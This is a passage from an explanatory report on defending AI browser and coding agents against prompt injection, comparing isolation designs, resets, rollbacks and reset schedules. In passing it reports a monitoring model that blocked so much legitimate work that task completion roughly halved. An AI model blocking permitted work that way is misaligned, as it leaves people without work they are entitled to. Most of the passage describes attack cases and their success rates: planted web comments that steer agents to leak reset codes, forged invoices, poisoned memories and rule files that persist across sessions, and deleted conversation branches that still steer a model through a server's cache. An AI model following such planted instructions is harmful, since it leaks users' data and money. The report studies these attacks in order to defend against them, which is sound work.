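Three models lost between 5 and 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9 because Anthropic's safety filters blocked fewer of its answers, not because SPIDES made it more capable. The filters had blocked some answers when the model's input contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept some of that text out of the input.

None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, although the researchers assumed that planted instructions would always take over a model that read them. Without a defence, 58 to 96% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. SOPGuard let through 53 to 73%, partly because it doesn't guard against harm within a single site. In one attack, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs and SPIDES in none.

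SPIDES also interrupted some harmless copying less often than SOPGuard. In one task, the agent had to copy a product name from a deals website to a price-comparison site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four. But SPIDES needed more approvals overall, with 1.84 per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. It also roughly doubled the estimated model cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

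The success rates may not carry over to real websites. SPIDES has so far been tested only by its own developers, with correct labels on every page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that also hides text the site's operator can't vouch for. On ten websites its developers built, agents completed about as many tasks with that system as without it, but on the SPIDES test sites they completed only 43 to 68% of tasks with it.

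On the open web, such labels would have to come from the operators of millions of sites. INTACT, the system in Iqbal's paper, avoids this by tracking which company's script created each part of a page. It shows the model one part at a time, so that text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the "Buy" button. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past the model with INTACT, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got past the model with INTACT could only produce a request for the user's approval. Dividing pages this way disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

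### Who draws the boundary

Each of these designs depends on somebody's judgement about what belongs together, and mistakes have different consequences.

| Design | Who sets the boundary | If it allows too much | If it allows too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | App developers define the apps, and the user approves exchanges between them | A malicious request reaches another app | The app lacks data, and the user has to supply it |
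| ceLLMate | Site developers or administrators write rules, a model selects them and the user confirms | The agent can take actions that the task doesn't need | The browser blocks part of the task |
| Chrome | Google's gating function, for each task | The agent can reach an unrelated account | The agent can't open a site it needs |
| SPIDES | Site operators label their pages, and the user lists trusted sites | Private data or the user's account loses protection | The user gets more requests for approval |

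The user's list in SPIDES can be wrong in two ways. If the manager leaves out the accounting service, SPIDES treats the firm's accounts as public information. If the manager includes a dishonest shop, the shop's operator can label malicious instructions as trustworthy.

### A supplier's page tries to reach the mailbox

Suppose the manager asks the agent to order oak from a named supplier's shop and enter the cost in the accounting service. The browser is also logged in to the firm's mailbox, which this task doesn't need. An attacker has planted a comment on the shop's website telling the agent to open the mailbox, find the latest password-reset code and paste it into the shop's contact form.

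ceLLMate would stop the attack when the browser tried to contact the mail site, because the rules for this task cover only the shop and the accounting service. Chrome should also stop it, provided that the gating function recognises the mailbox as irrelevant. A version of IsolateGPT with one model per site would ask the manager for permission and warn that the request didn't fit the plan. SPIDES would normally hide the comment. If the agent revealed it, opening the mailbox would need the manager's approval.

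The attack is harder to stop if the order is in the mailbox, since the agent then has a good reason to go there. Chrome's list would include both sites and wouldn't prevent the agent from copying a code from one to the other. ceLLMate doesn't track where data comes from, but would still block the contact form if the rules for the shop allowed only searching and ordering. IsolateGPT would ask for permission, perhaps without a warning, because the plan now includes e-mail. SPIDES would handle this case best, because the code's label would show that the shop may not receive it.

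### Harm on a permitted site

Now suppose the manager asks the agent to pay an invoice that a supplier has e-mailed, but an attacker has sent a convincing copy with a different account number. The agent has to read the mailbox and use the bank to do this task. The amount is what the manager expects, so only the recipient is wrong.

None of the boundaries distinguishes this payment from a genuine one. The mailbox and the bank are both relevant to the task, so Chrome would allow access to them. The payment would meet ceLLMate's rules if they limited only the amount, and IsolateGPT's hub would treat passing the account number between the two apps as normal. Chrome and IsolateGPT would ask the user to confirm the payment, but the prompt would be the same for the real invoice. SPIDES would also ask, because the account number comes from untrusted text. Its tests assumed that the user always recognises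 an unsafe request, but a busy manager may not compare account numbers.

A more precise check is possible if the user can say in advance exactly what the agent may do. *The Agent Clicks Approve* tested this against its billing-export attack and a similar one that directed an account's billing data to an outside address. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in all 73 runs. When one of the models was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. The researchers then gave the online service a list, fixed before the agent started, of what the user's task authorised. The service rejected all 70 malicious requests and accepted all 73 legitimate ones.

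The furniture maker could do something similar if its bank let the manager save the suppliers' account numbers and refused the agent's payments to any other account. That would stop the payment to the forged account. The manager would have to check a new supplier's account number another way, such as by telephone.

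## What does a reset remove, and what survives it?

Boundaries between sessions, sites and tools limit what an attacker can reach during an attack. A reset is meant to end the attacker's influence afterwards. How well it works depends on which parts of the system the host resets.

### Four kinds of reset

Clearing the conversation removes an attacker's hidden text from the model's input, but the browser stays logged in and any files or notes the agent saved are still there.

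Wiping the browser profile logs the agent out everywhere. If the host doesn't also clear the conversation, the agent is still compromised and may ask the manager to log in again.

Rebuilding the machine from an image replaces its operating system, programs and files with a standard copy prepared in advance. This removes malware, provided the image is clean. Mudryi and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with the image, for example by altering the program that controls the browser so that it sends out session cookies. Every rebuild would then reinstall the malware.

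Rolling back to a checkpoint restores a state the system saved earlier, so the agent keeps the work it had finished by then. The checkpoint has to be older than the compromise. If hidden text takes over the agent at 10:00 and the manager notices at 10:30, restoring a checkpoint from 10:15 brings back the compromised conversation.

### The recovery boundary

The recovery boundary is the set of things that a reset or rollback restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems that have checkpoints and found boundaries at three levels.

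The narrowest reset affects only the agent framework's own records, such as the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, saves these records after each round of steps. A developer can restart from any saved point, but this doesn't undo changes the agent has made to files since then.

At the second level, the boundary includes the working files. Cline, a coding agent, saves a copy of the project folder, called a checkpoint, after the agent changes a file or runs a command. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both, but not running programs or files outside the folder. Hermes, a general-purpose agent with a similar feature, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and skips files larger than 10 MB. If nobody notices a compromise for more than 20 turns in which the agent changes files, there may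 be no clean checkpoint left.

The widest boundary covers the whole operating system or virtual machine. E2B, a service that provides sandboxes for agents, can save a sandbox's files and memory, including its running programs, and start a new sandbox from that copy. The new sandbox would restore a browser with its open tabs and logins, but it would also restore any attacker's program that was running when E2B made the copy.

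None of these boundaries includes the outside world. After a rollback, the agent's records may date from 10:00 and its files from 10:30, while the bank account is unchanged. This mismatch can itself cause harm, such as paying the same invoice twice.

### Where an attacker's influence can remain

| Place | What an attack might leave there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Hidden instructions, or a plan based on them | A fresh conversation, or a rollback of the framework's records |
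| Long-term memory | A false note, such as a supplier's new bank details | Deleting the note and all copies of its content, or restoring the memory from before the attack |
| Browser storage | Logins, or background scripts from a hostile site | A new browser profile or a rebuilt machine |
| Downloaded files | Malware, or a document with hidden instructions | A rebuilt machine, or a rollback that covers the download folder |
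| Configuration files | An instruction that the host loads into every new conversation | A rebuilt machine, or a rollback that covers these files |
| Model server | Stored results from text that the host has deleted | Rebuilding the server's cache or restoring an earlier copy |
| Outside accounts | A mail-forwarding rule, an approved app, a stolen password | No reset; somebody has to change the account itself |

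Every rollback in the table has to restore a state from before the attack. Rebuilding a machine removes only what was on that machine, so the attacker's text returns if the agent's memory is in a cloud database or the host copies the old configuration folder onto each new machine.

Configuration files are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how agents load rule files from the project folder into the model's input. If an attacker gets the agent to add a line to such a file, that line reaches every later session in the same folder, even though each session starts with an empty conversation. A rule against changing the file may not help, since the model can ignore it. The paper cites a study by Yan in which 84 to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the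 host.

### How readily agents trust their memory

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested how browser agents respond to false entries in their stored context. The researchers wrote these entries directly into storage, as an attacker might through a malicious browser extension or an insecure cloud database. They changed the memory of one open-source agent, Browser Use, and the list of planned steps of another, Agent-E. Both agents used GPT-4o and attempted 45 ordinary web tasks while the researchers tried to make them send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site.

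Without defences, injections through web pages and through stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then marked web content as data and added security guidelines to the agents' instructions. These defences greatly reduced the success of web-page injections against Agent-E, but a single false entry in its plan still succeeded in 46% of cases. False entries in Browser Use's memory succeeded in up to 63% of cases.

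The most successful entries led from the user's task to the attacker's goal in plausible steps. For a recipe search, the false plan might tell the agent to find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to choose the nearest one, and send the address to the attacker's site. On Browser Use, entries unrelated to the task succeeded only 19% of the time.

These results show that defences against malicious web pages may not protect an agent from its own stored text, but not how often an attacker could get text into storage. Agent-E's plan also lasts only one session, so a fresh session would have removed it.

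*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only post text on a website. In its example, an agent shopping for a game controller cover sees a product page with hidden instructions, and a record of the visit is kept in its memory. Days later, the user asks the agent to research games on Reddit. The host retrieves the old record because the topics are similar, and the agent posts a favourable review of the attacker's product.

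The researchers tested about 280 pairs of tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. The attacks succeeded in 0 to 22.3% of cases under normal conditions, depending on the model and the wording. Agents were more vulnerable when the website seemed broken. In one test, 40% of clicks did nothing, scrolling went in the wrong direction and typed text came out garbled. The hidden text told the agent to open the attacker's link if it had such problems. GPT-5-mini did so in 32.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the site worked.

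Limiting an agent to the sites its current task needs would not prevent this attack, because the later task gives the agent a legitimate reason to use the second site. The success rates apply only if the memory has stored the malicious text and retrieved it at the right time, because Zou and colleagues inserted the text into recorded visits themselves and chose later tasks on related topics.

### From a document to a later session

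Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, measured whether agents saved a false memory and whether it later affected what they did. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, which are not primarily browser agents, in a simulated office with e-mail, a calendar, shared documents and forms. Each agent answered a harmless question about a document. A passage in the middle of the document, worded like a request from the user, contained a rule for the agent to remember, such as inviting an extra person to every calendar event it creates. In a new session, the user then asked the agent to create a calendar event.

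OpenClaw saved the malicious rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. When the rule was in memory, OpenClaw followed it in 55.5% of new sessions and Claude Code in 81.7%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 41% of the documents would cause a leak with OpenClaw and 55% with Claude Code, if the user later asked for a matching task. Claude Code ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in these tests, so the results may differ with Anthropic's own models.

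The first session often showed few signs of the attack. When Claude Code ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it leaked data in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document, but in 70% of later sessions. The only visible sign in the first session was usually a new note in memory. Huang and colleagues added a defence to the agents' instructions. It often reduced how many rules the agents saved, but it helped little once a rule was in memory.

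*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory, so an explicit request to remember something isn't the only danger. A host that wants to end persistence therefore has to deal with the memory as well as the conversation.

### Cleaning a poisoned memory

Wiping the whole memory is the simplest solution, but the furniture maker would also lose notes about delivery times and customers' preferences. To delete only the malicious entries, somebody has to find them. Mudryi and colleagues suggest having a second model review the memory, or searching it for unusually predictable text, which may indicate a known attack. Neither check is likely to catch a false note that a timber supplier has changed banks, because a genuine note would look the same.

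Deleting the right note may still leave copies of its content. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain that agents often turn old notes into summaries, search indexes and reusable procedures. If the agent has already summarized the firm's suppliers, the false account number may remain in that summary after the manager deletes the original note.

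Restoring the whole memory from before the attack avoids this search but loses newer notes. Rollback was also the rarest capability Ding and colleagues found. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offered any form of it, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works published before 2025 offered rollback, while 9.5% of those from 2026 did. Some of the 27 restore only internal records and can't undo a payment or other external effect. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how well recovery succeeded after an attack had corrupted the agent's state, or what resources the recovery required.

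The survey counts research works, not products in use, and it isn't exhaustive. Rollback may be more common in practice, since LangGraph and Cline both offer it. The low count is better evidence that researchers have neglected recovery than that users lack tools for it.

A host can also make the memory easier to clean. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new notes in an untrusted area until the host has checked them. Only fixed-format entries with little authority can move into the trusted memory that the agent loads automatically. After an attack, the host could discard the untrusted area and keep the rest. The drawback is that the agent can no longer rely on free-form notes, which are often the most convenient.

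### What an abandoned branch leaves on the model server

Deleting text from a conversation doesn't always remove its influence on the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment from Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), in which state left on a model server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

A model server stores intermediate results from the text it has processed in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Suppose an agent explores an option and the user rejects it. The host deletes that branch from the conversation but continues with the same cache. The model then still works from results computed partly from the deleted text.

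In the experiment, an agent had to send a sensitive document to the finance desk. An abandoned branch of the conversation had named a different recipient, chosen by the attacker. Zhang and Yang tested seven openly available models on nine cases each, combining three ways for the attacker's text to arrive with three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases.

With the old cache, the agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 cases, although the attacker's text was no longer in the request. It never did so after the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation. Replacing the attacker's words in the abandoned branch with the same number of neutral ones also eliminated all 25 failures, which confirmed that they came from the meaning of the deleted text rather than the length of the cache. In 7 of the 21 cases with the mildest wording, the text didn't have to be a command,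 and mentioning the attacker's address as a recipient was enough.

The 25 failures were spread unevenly across the models. Two models failed in all nine cases, one in six, one in a single case and three in none. The proportion of failures therefore depends heavily on which models were chosen and is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice.

Zhang and Yang repeated the test with LangGraph's rollback feature and five of the models. LangGraph restored its own records every time, but the agent still sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases because the rollback did not cover the cache. In a separate test with the same five models, an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14.

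The problem arises only when an application keeps using a cache from before the rollback. The popular server programs vLLM and SGLang are not affected in standard operation, because they reuse stored results only for text that is in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. For such services, Shah and Kathrotia recommend either resending the whole conversation without the server's saved session or changing the beginning of the request so that it no longer matches the old cache.

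### Stolen passwords and tokens

Once an agent has sent the bank password to an attacker, resetting the agent cannot remove the attacker's copy. The manager has to change the password at the bank. Mudryi and colleagues list revoking credentials among their practical security measures.

A reset also doesn't revoke stolen cookies and access tokens, which can let an attacker in without the password. Wiping the agent's browser profile deletes only the agent's copies, and the stolen ones remain valid until they expire or the service cancels them. Some services keep existing sessions open after a password change, so the manager also has to log out all devices.

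An attacker's access sometimes survives a password change. A forwarding rule in the mailbox keeps sending out copies of new messages, and an outside app that the agent approved keeps its access. The manager has to remove both in the account's settings.

At the furniture maker, the manager should secure the mailbox first, because an attacker who can read it can request new passwords for the other services. It's safest to do this from a computer the agent has never used. The manager should log the agent in again only after the reset, or the compromised session might leak the new passwords too.

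Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when nobody notices a theft. Ding and colleagues describe a protocol in which a helper agent's permissions lapse soon after the agent that granted them stops running. Short expiry times don't help much if the attacker also has the password and can log in to get a new token.

### Returning to the same page

Resetting an agent leaves it as vulnerable as it was before the attack. If the malicious e-mail is still in the inbox, or a malicious comment is still on a supplier's page, the furniture maker's agent may read it again when it restarts the task.

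The risk on the second visit is probably higher than the published average, because the attack has already worked once in the agent's situation. In the earlier example, an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average but 10% of the time in vulnerable situations, so the next visit would have a 10% chance of another compromise if nothing else changed.

The host therefore has to block the source as well as reset the agent, for instance by quarantining the e-mail. It needs to keep its list of blocked sources outside the state it resets, or each reset will erase the list. An attacker can still post the same text elsewhere.

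Somebody has to identify the source before it can be blocked. Shah and Kathrotia built a logging system that labels each piece of text with its origin and follows it through summaries, memory and actions. In 120 simulated runs with deliberate faults, including injections and incomplete rollbacks, the full records identified the step that caused the problem in 98.3% of runs, compared with 10.8% and 16.7% for two more conventional logs. The researchers chose the faults and ran them on their own software, so the system may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. Its records would be especially useful for poisoned memories, because the harmful page may be one the agent visited weeks earlier.

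## How often should an agent be reset, and what does each reset cost?

A host can reset an agent when something looks wrong, on a fixed schedule, or after every task. Resetting on suspicion interrupts the least work, but it depends on somebody noticing the attack, which can take a long time. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* (Nagarajan and Sood, 2014) cites a 2013 industry report in which intruders went undiscovered for an average of more than 34 days. Agents may be no easier to watch. Huang, Zhang and Jia found that the only early sign of a poisoned memory is usually a new note.

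A scheduled reset doesn't depend on detecting the compromise. If the furniture maker's host resets the agent every hour, an undetected compromise lasts half an hour on average and never more than an hour, provided the reset undoes everything the attacker changed.

A reset after every task also ends unnoticed compromises, and it loses no unfinished work. However, the agent stays exposed for as long as the task lasts, which might be three minutes for paying an invoice or a whole afternoon for finding oak suppliers. A host could therefore reset after every task and also limit the length of each session.

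### Self-cleansing servers

Scheduled resets come from research on web servers. In the 2000s, Arun Sood and colleagues at George Mason University developed "self-cleansing intrusion tolerance", in which several virtual machines run copies of the same server. Some are online while the system rebuilds the others from a clean image. When a machine has been online for its allotted time, a clean one replaces it, whether or not anyone has detected an intrusion.

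Bangalore and Sood (2009) report in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)* that rotating servers cut a server's exposure from months to less than a minute, with little effect on response times. In a test by Nagarajan and Sood, replacing a machine took 44 seconds. If this happened while the attacker was trying a list of likely passwords, the attacker had to find the new machine and start again, which took an extra 166 seconds.

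Sood argues for combining scheduled cleansing with detection mainly because of slow theft. *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server security* (2008) quotes him as saying that attackers steal data at low rates because detectors look for sudden increases. Regular cleansing interrupts the theft in every cycle. Combining the two therefore limits both how fast an attacker can take data unnoticed and how long each theft can continue.

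Web servers suit this method unusually well. They handle short requests and can store important data elsewhere, so replacing one loses very little. Resetting an agent can lose more, because its session may contain a long conversation, several logins and a half-finished order.

### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) uses a game to study how often a defender should reset a system if the attacker keeps coming back. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a computer. Either player can take control at any time by pressing a button, but every press has a cost. Players can't see each other's presses, and can find out who had control only by pressing their own button. Each player's score is their time in control minus the cost of their presses.

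The defender's press represents a reset. Suppose each press deducts one minute of control from the defender's score and four minutes from the attacker's. Both players press at regular intervals from a random starting point. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing pace, the defender presses every 8 minutes and the attacker every 32. A takeover begins at a random point between two resets, so it lasts four minutes on average. This gain equals the deduction for the press, so the attacker scores zero. The defender controls the computer seven eighths of the time and, after deductions for resets, scores 75% of the maximum.

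This is an example of the game's main result for regular play, which is that the player whose press costs more scores zero in equilibrium. If the defender resets slightly more often than every eight minutes, each takeover earns the attacker less than it costs, and a rational attacker gives up. In general, the interval between resets has to be shorter than twice the attacker's cost per takeover, measured in time. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make the cost of a reset low enough to reset often, and they consider virtual machines promising for this.

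An attacker who learns a regular reset schedule can strike immediately after each reset and control the system almost all the time. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) applies this to the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days, and recommends random intervals instead. In its example, the defender would have to reset more often than every four minutes to make such an attacker give up.

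Attackers who use prompt injection are harder to discourage because each attempt is cheap. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a takeover may cost very little.

The game also assumes that a player controls either the whole resource or none of it, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps this assumption. But a real attacker who has copied a password still has it after the reset. A host also gets no signal showing whether the session it just discarded was compromised. It could keep a copy for inspection, which would be worthwhile because van Dijk and colleagues found that any information about the opponent's moves helps a player.

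### A simple rule for the interval

A simpler calculation assumes that attacks occur at random, rather than being chosen by an opponent who reacts. Suppose compromises occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each causes harm worth d per hour until it ends. The host resets the agent every τ hours, at a cost of c per reset.

There are 1/τ resets an hour, so they cost c/τ. A compromise begins at a random point between two resets and lasts τ/2 on average, so the expected harm is λ × d × τ/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is therefore roughly

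c/τ + λdτ/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

τ = √(2c/(λd)).

Apart from the units, these are the defender's losses in FlipIt when the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The approximation holds when two compromises in one interval are unlikely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent meets ten injections an hour and follows 0.1% of them, so λ = 0.01 compromises an hour. Suppose also that a compromised agent does d = $50 of damage an hour, and that each reset costs c = $0.25, which is about the cost of a 40-second login for an employee whose time is worth $22.50 an hour. The best interval between resets is then one hour.

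| Interval | Cost of resets per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $2.50 | $0.03 | $2.53 |
| 30 minutes | $0.50 | $0.13 | $0.63 |
| 1 hour | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 2 hours | $0.13 | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| 8 hours | $0.03 | $2.00 | $2.03 |

Resetting twice or half as often as ideal adds only 25% to the total. This is useful because nobody knows λ precisely. A firm that underestimates λ by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as it should be, which adds that same 25%. An error by a factor of 100 would raise the total to about five times the minimum.

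The reset cost matters as much as the attack rate. If the manager has to log in to all five services again, c rises to $1.25, the best interval to 2.2 hours and the total to $1.12 an hour. If a reset costs a quarter of a cent, the best interval is six minutes and the total is $0.05 an hour. By this calculation, a reset after every six-minute task makes sense only when resets are very cheap or attacks are more frequent or harmful than assumed here. But resetting after every task also keeps a compromised session from getting the next task's logins, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

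If resets are timed randomly, with one equally likely at every moment, the average compromise lasts τ instead of τ/2, because some gaps are much longer than others and more attacks fall into the long ones. In the illustration, this raises the lowest possible total cost from $0.50 to $0.71 an hour. This agrees with FlipIt, where regular intervals beat random ones with the same average unless the attacker can learn the schedule.

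A detector makes scheduled resets less urgent. If it catches three quarters of compromises immediately, scheduled resets have to deal with only the remaining quarter, so the best interval doubles to two hours and the total cost falls to about $0.25 an hour. False alarms reduce this saving because each one triggers another reset.

### Where the rule fails

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but the furniture maker's €18,000 payment does all its damage at once. If every compromise led to such a payment, the expected loss at λ = 0.01 would be €180 an hour. Changing the reset interval would barely change this loss, because the agent needs only a few seconds to pay.

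The rule also fails when the agent faces the same attack after every reset. If the agent rereads a malicious e-mail at the start of each session, with a 10% chance of being taken over each time, the attacker controls it for a tenth of the time on average. At d = $50, this costs $5 an hour regardless of session length, so more frequent resets only add to the total cost. More frequent resets also don't help if the attacker's influence survives them, for example as a note in the agent's memory.

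### What checkpoints cost the computer

Each reset takes computer time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents, presented in November 2026, that has the fastest published results for whole sandboxes. It saves and restores an agent's files together with the memory of its running programs. If a system restored only the files, a program could continue with outdated information about their contents.

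In the tests, the agent searched for a way to repair a program by trying several approaches and returning to earlier points when one failed. Each search needed about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox, run on the researchers' own server | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
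| Copying files and repeating the agent's actions | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms |

The last method saves only the original project files, so it has to restart the agent and repeat its actions to restore a later point. Copying files takes 4% of the 14.2 seconds.

DeltaBox is faster because little changes between checkpoints. On average, a step altered 12.2% of the agent's memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox arranges the files in layers, and only the top layer can change. When the agent edits a file, DeltaBox writes the changed blocks to the top layer and leaves the original below untouched. To save a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore a checkpoint, it switches to the earlier set of layers, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds however old the checkpoint is.

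Memory works similarly. The agent's program makes a frozen copy of itself, and the two share all their memory until one changes something. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox starts a new copy from the frozen one. If it has deleted the frozen copy to free memory, it uses a saved image instead, and the restore takes 9.29 milliseconds. DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model's answer, so saving causes no delay.

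The E2B setup also saved only the changes, so that isn't the whole explanation. E2B pauses and resumes an entire virtual machine, and about 61% of its restore time was spent waiting for the agent inside to respond again. DeltaBox instead leaves the virtual machine running and replaces only the agent's programs and files.

In the search tasks, checkpoints and restores took up 1 to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox and 41.5% with E2B. The difference hardly matters for an hourly security reset, because saving and restoring once with E2B takes 1.5 seconds, or 0.04% of an hour. Even the 14-second method would take only 0.4%.

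Fast checkpoints would be more useful to a host that saves the agent's state before every action so it can return to the last moment before an attack. *Building Browser Agents* reports 6.8 seconds per step. At that speed, a 1.07-second save would make each step 16% longer, but DeltaBox could save while the agent waits for the model. Keeping many checkpoints uses memory, though. Without limits, DeltaBox's memory use grew to 4.7 times its initial level within 28 checkpoints. The researchers kept it steady by deleting checkpoints the search could no longer use and by not saving after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of all steps.

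Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to speed up search and model training, and did not test it against an attacker. Its checkpoints leave out the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's project folder, so anything an attacker changes there survives a restore. The fastest restore works only for an agent that runs as a single process with a single thread. Modern browsers run many processes, so DeltaBox would have to restore them with its slower method, which the researchers timed only on coding tasks.

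### What a rollback costs in lost work

A restore that takes two milliseconds can still discard an hour of work. One way to lose less is to treat each risky command as a transaction, which either finishes or is fully undone. The sandbox in Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) works this way. It lets harmless commands run, blocks a list of destructive ones and copies the agent's working folder before any other command. If the command reports an error, the sandbox restores the copy; otherwise, it keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

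The sandbox restored the folder in all 20 trials in which a command failed. Copying the 250 MB folder raised the average time for installing a software package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the increase between these times is 39%. He did not measure whether the sandbox changed how many tasks agents completed.

Rolling back only when a command fails is a poor defence against prompt injection. A command that uploads the firm's customer list to an attacker reports success, so the sandbox would keep the result and delete the copy needed for a rollback. A harmless command that fails because of a typo would trigger a rollback, though this would set the agent back only one command.

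*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about lost work. It describes a system that saves the conversation and the working folder each time the model makes a decision, so the agent can return to any earlier point in its task. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The host then restores the checkpoint and adds the note to the conversation.

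The researchers compared this with three alternatives on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks, and compared two of those alternatives on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark. In every case, a program checked the agent's work and reported the first unmet requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| After a failed check, the agent | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
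|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Continues, while a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Starts again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewinds to a checkpoint it chooses | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Starting again helped on MettleBench but reduced success by eight points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. So a full reset doesn't always reduce the number of tasks completed, and it can even help an agent recover from its own mistakes. But these agents restarted only after failing a check. Scheduled resets would probably reduce task completion more, because they would also interrupt agents that are doing well.

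One of the tasks shows how a full restart loses work. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and produce a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. After making the repairs, it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that restarted got the files back but lost its repairs, and it restarted 26 times without meeting all of the task's ten requirements. The agent with AgentRewind went back to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and met all ten.

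The gain from rewinding depended on restoring everything together. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4's success on MettleBench fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for continuing without rewinding. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%.

Leaving out the note reduced success to 51.2%. But the note is also a security risk, because a compromised agent could write the attacker's instructions into it, and the host would carry them back into the clean conversation. The agents that started from the beginning also received notes, but ordinary software compiled these from the results of the checks. A host that resets a suspected agent could do the same and pass on only what it has verified itself.

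In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind. A compromised agent can't be left to make that decision, so the host would have to choose both the moment and the checkpoint. Zhuang and colleagues' experiment involved no attacks, and they don't report how much time saving and restoring added. Like Yan's sandbox, their system restores only the working folder.

Resetting an agent on suspicion risks losing legitimate work to false alarms. In the second row of the table, the monitoring model blocked so much legitimate work that GPT-5.4 completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without the monitor, though GPT-5.4 mini was hardly affected. The monitor blocked only single actions, and the agents might have lost even more work if each false alarm had caused a full reset.

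### Rollback in a browser

Web agents have used rollback mainly to navigate websites. *WebRollback* (2025) lets an agent return to an earlier page after a wrong turn. The agent decides when to go back and how far, and the browser then opens that page's address. The paper reports that this helped on two web-navigation benchmarks, both with models given no extra training and with small models trained for the purpose.

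Reopening an earlier web address is easy, but it restores very little. A shop's server still has the items the agent added to the basket, and the browser still has its cookies. According to the paper, undoing an action on real websites can be much harder or impossible. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an external effect. Reopening an earlier address does none of these completely.

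For browser agents, researchers have measured how long a fresh session takes to start, how much memory it needs and how some websites treat a new profile. No published experiment appears to have measured how many tasks a browser agent completes when it is reset at different intervals. Results from coding agents are a poor substitute, because a coding agent's work is mostly in files that the host can save. Much of a browser agent's work is in half-completed forms, open pages and logins, and a website may end a login or empty a form during a reset.

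The furniture maker could reduce the loss by having the host save each oak supplier's details outside the session as soon as the agent finishes with that company's website. A reset would then erase only the visit in progress and any logins, rather than the whole afternoon's work. However, if an attacker has already made the agent record a false telephone number, the host will save that too.

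## Can rolling back make matters worse?

A rollback restores the agent's state but does not undo its actions in the outside world. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays a timber supplier €1,200 at 10:20. Ten minutes later the agent gets stuck, and the host restores a checkpoint from 10:00. In the restored conversation the invoice is still unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The checkpoint is sound, but the firm would have paid only once without the rollback.

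Starting a fresh session can cause the same problem. If the host discards a session after the payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid in the accounting service, the agent will find an open invoice in the inbox in its next session and may pay it again. Every scheduled reset carries this risk.

### Execution continuity

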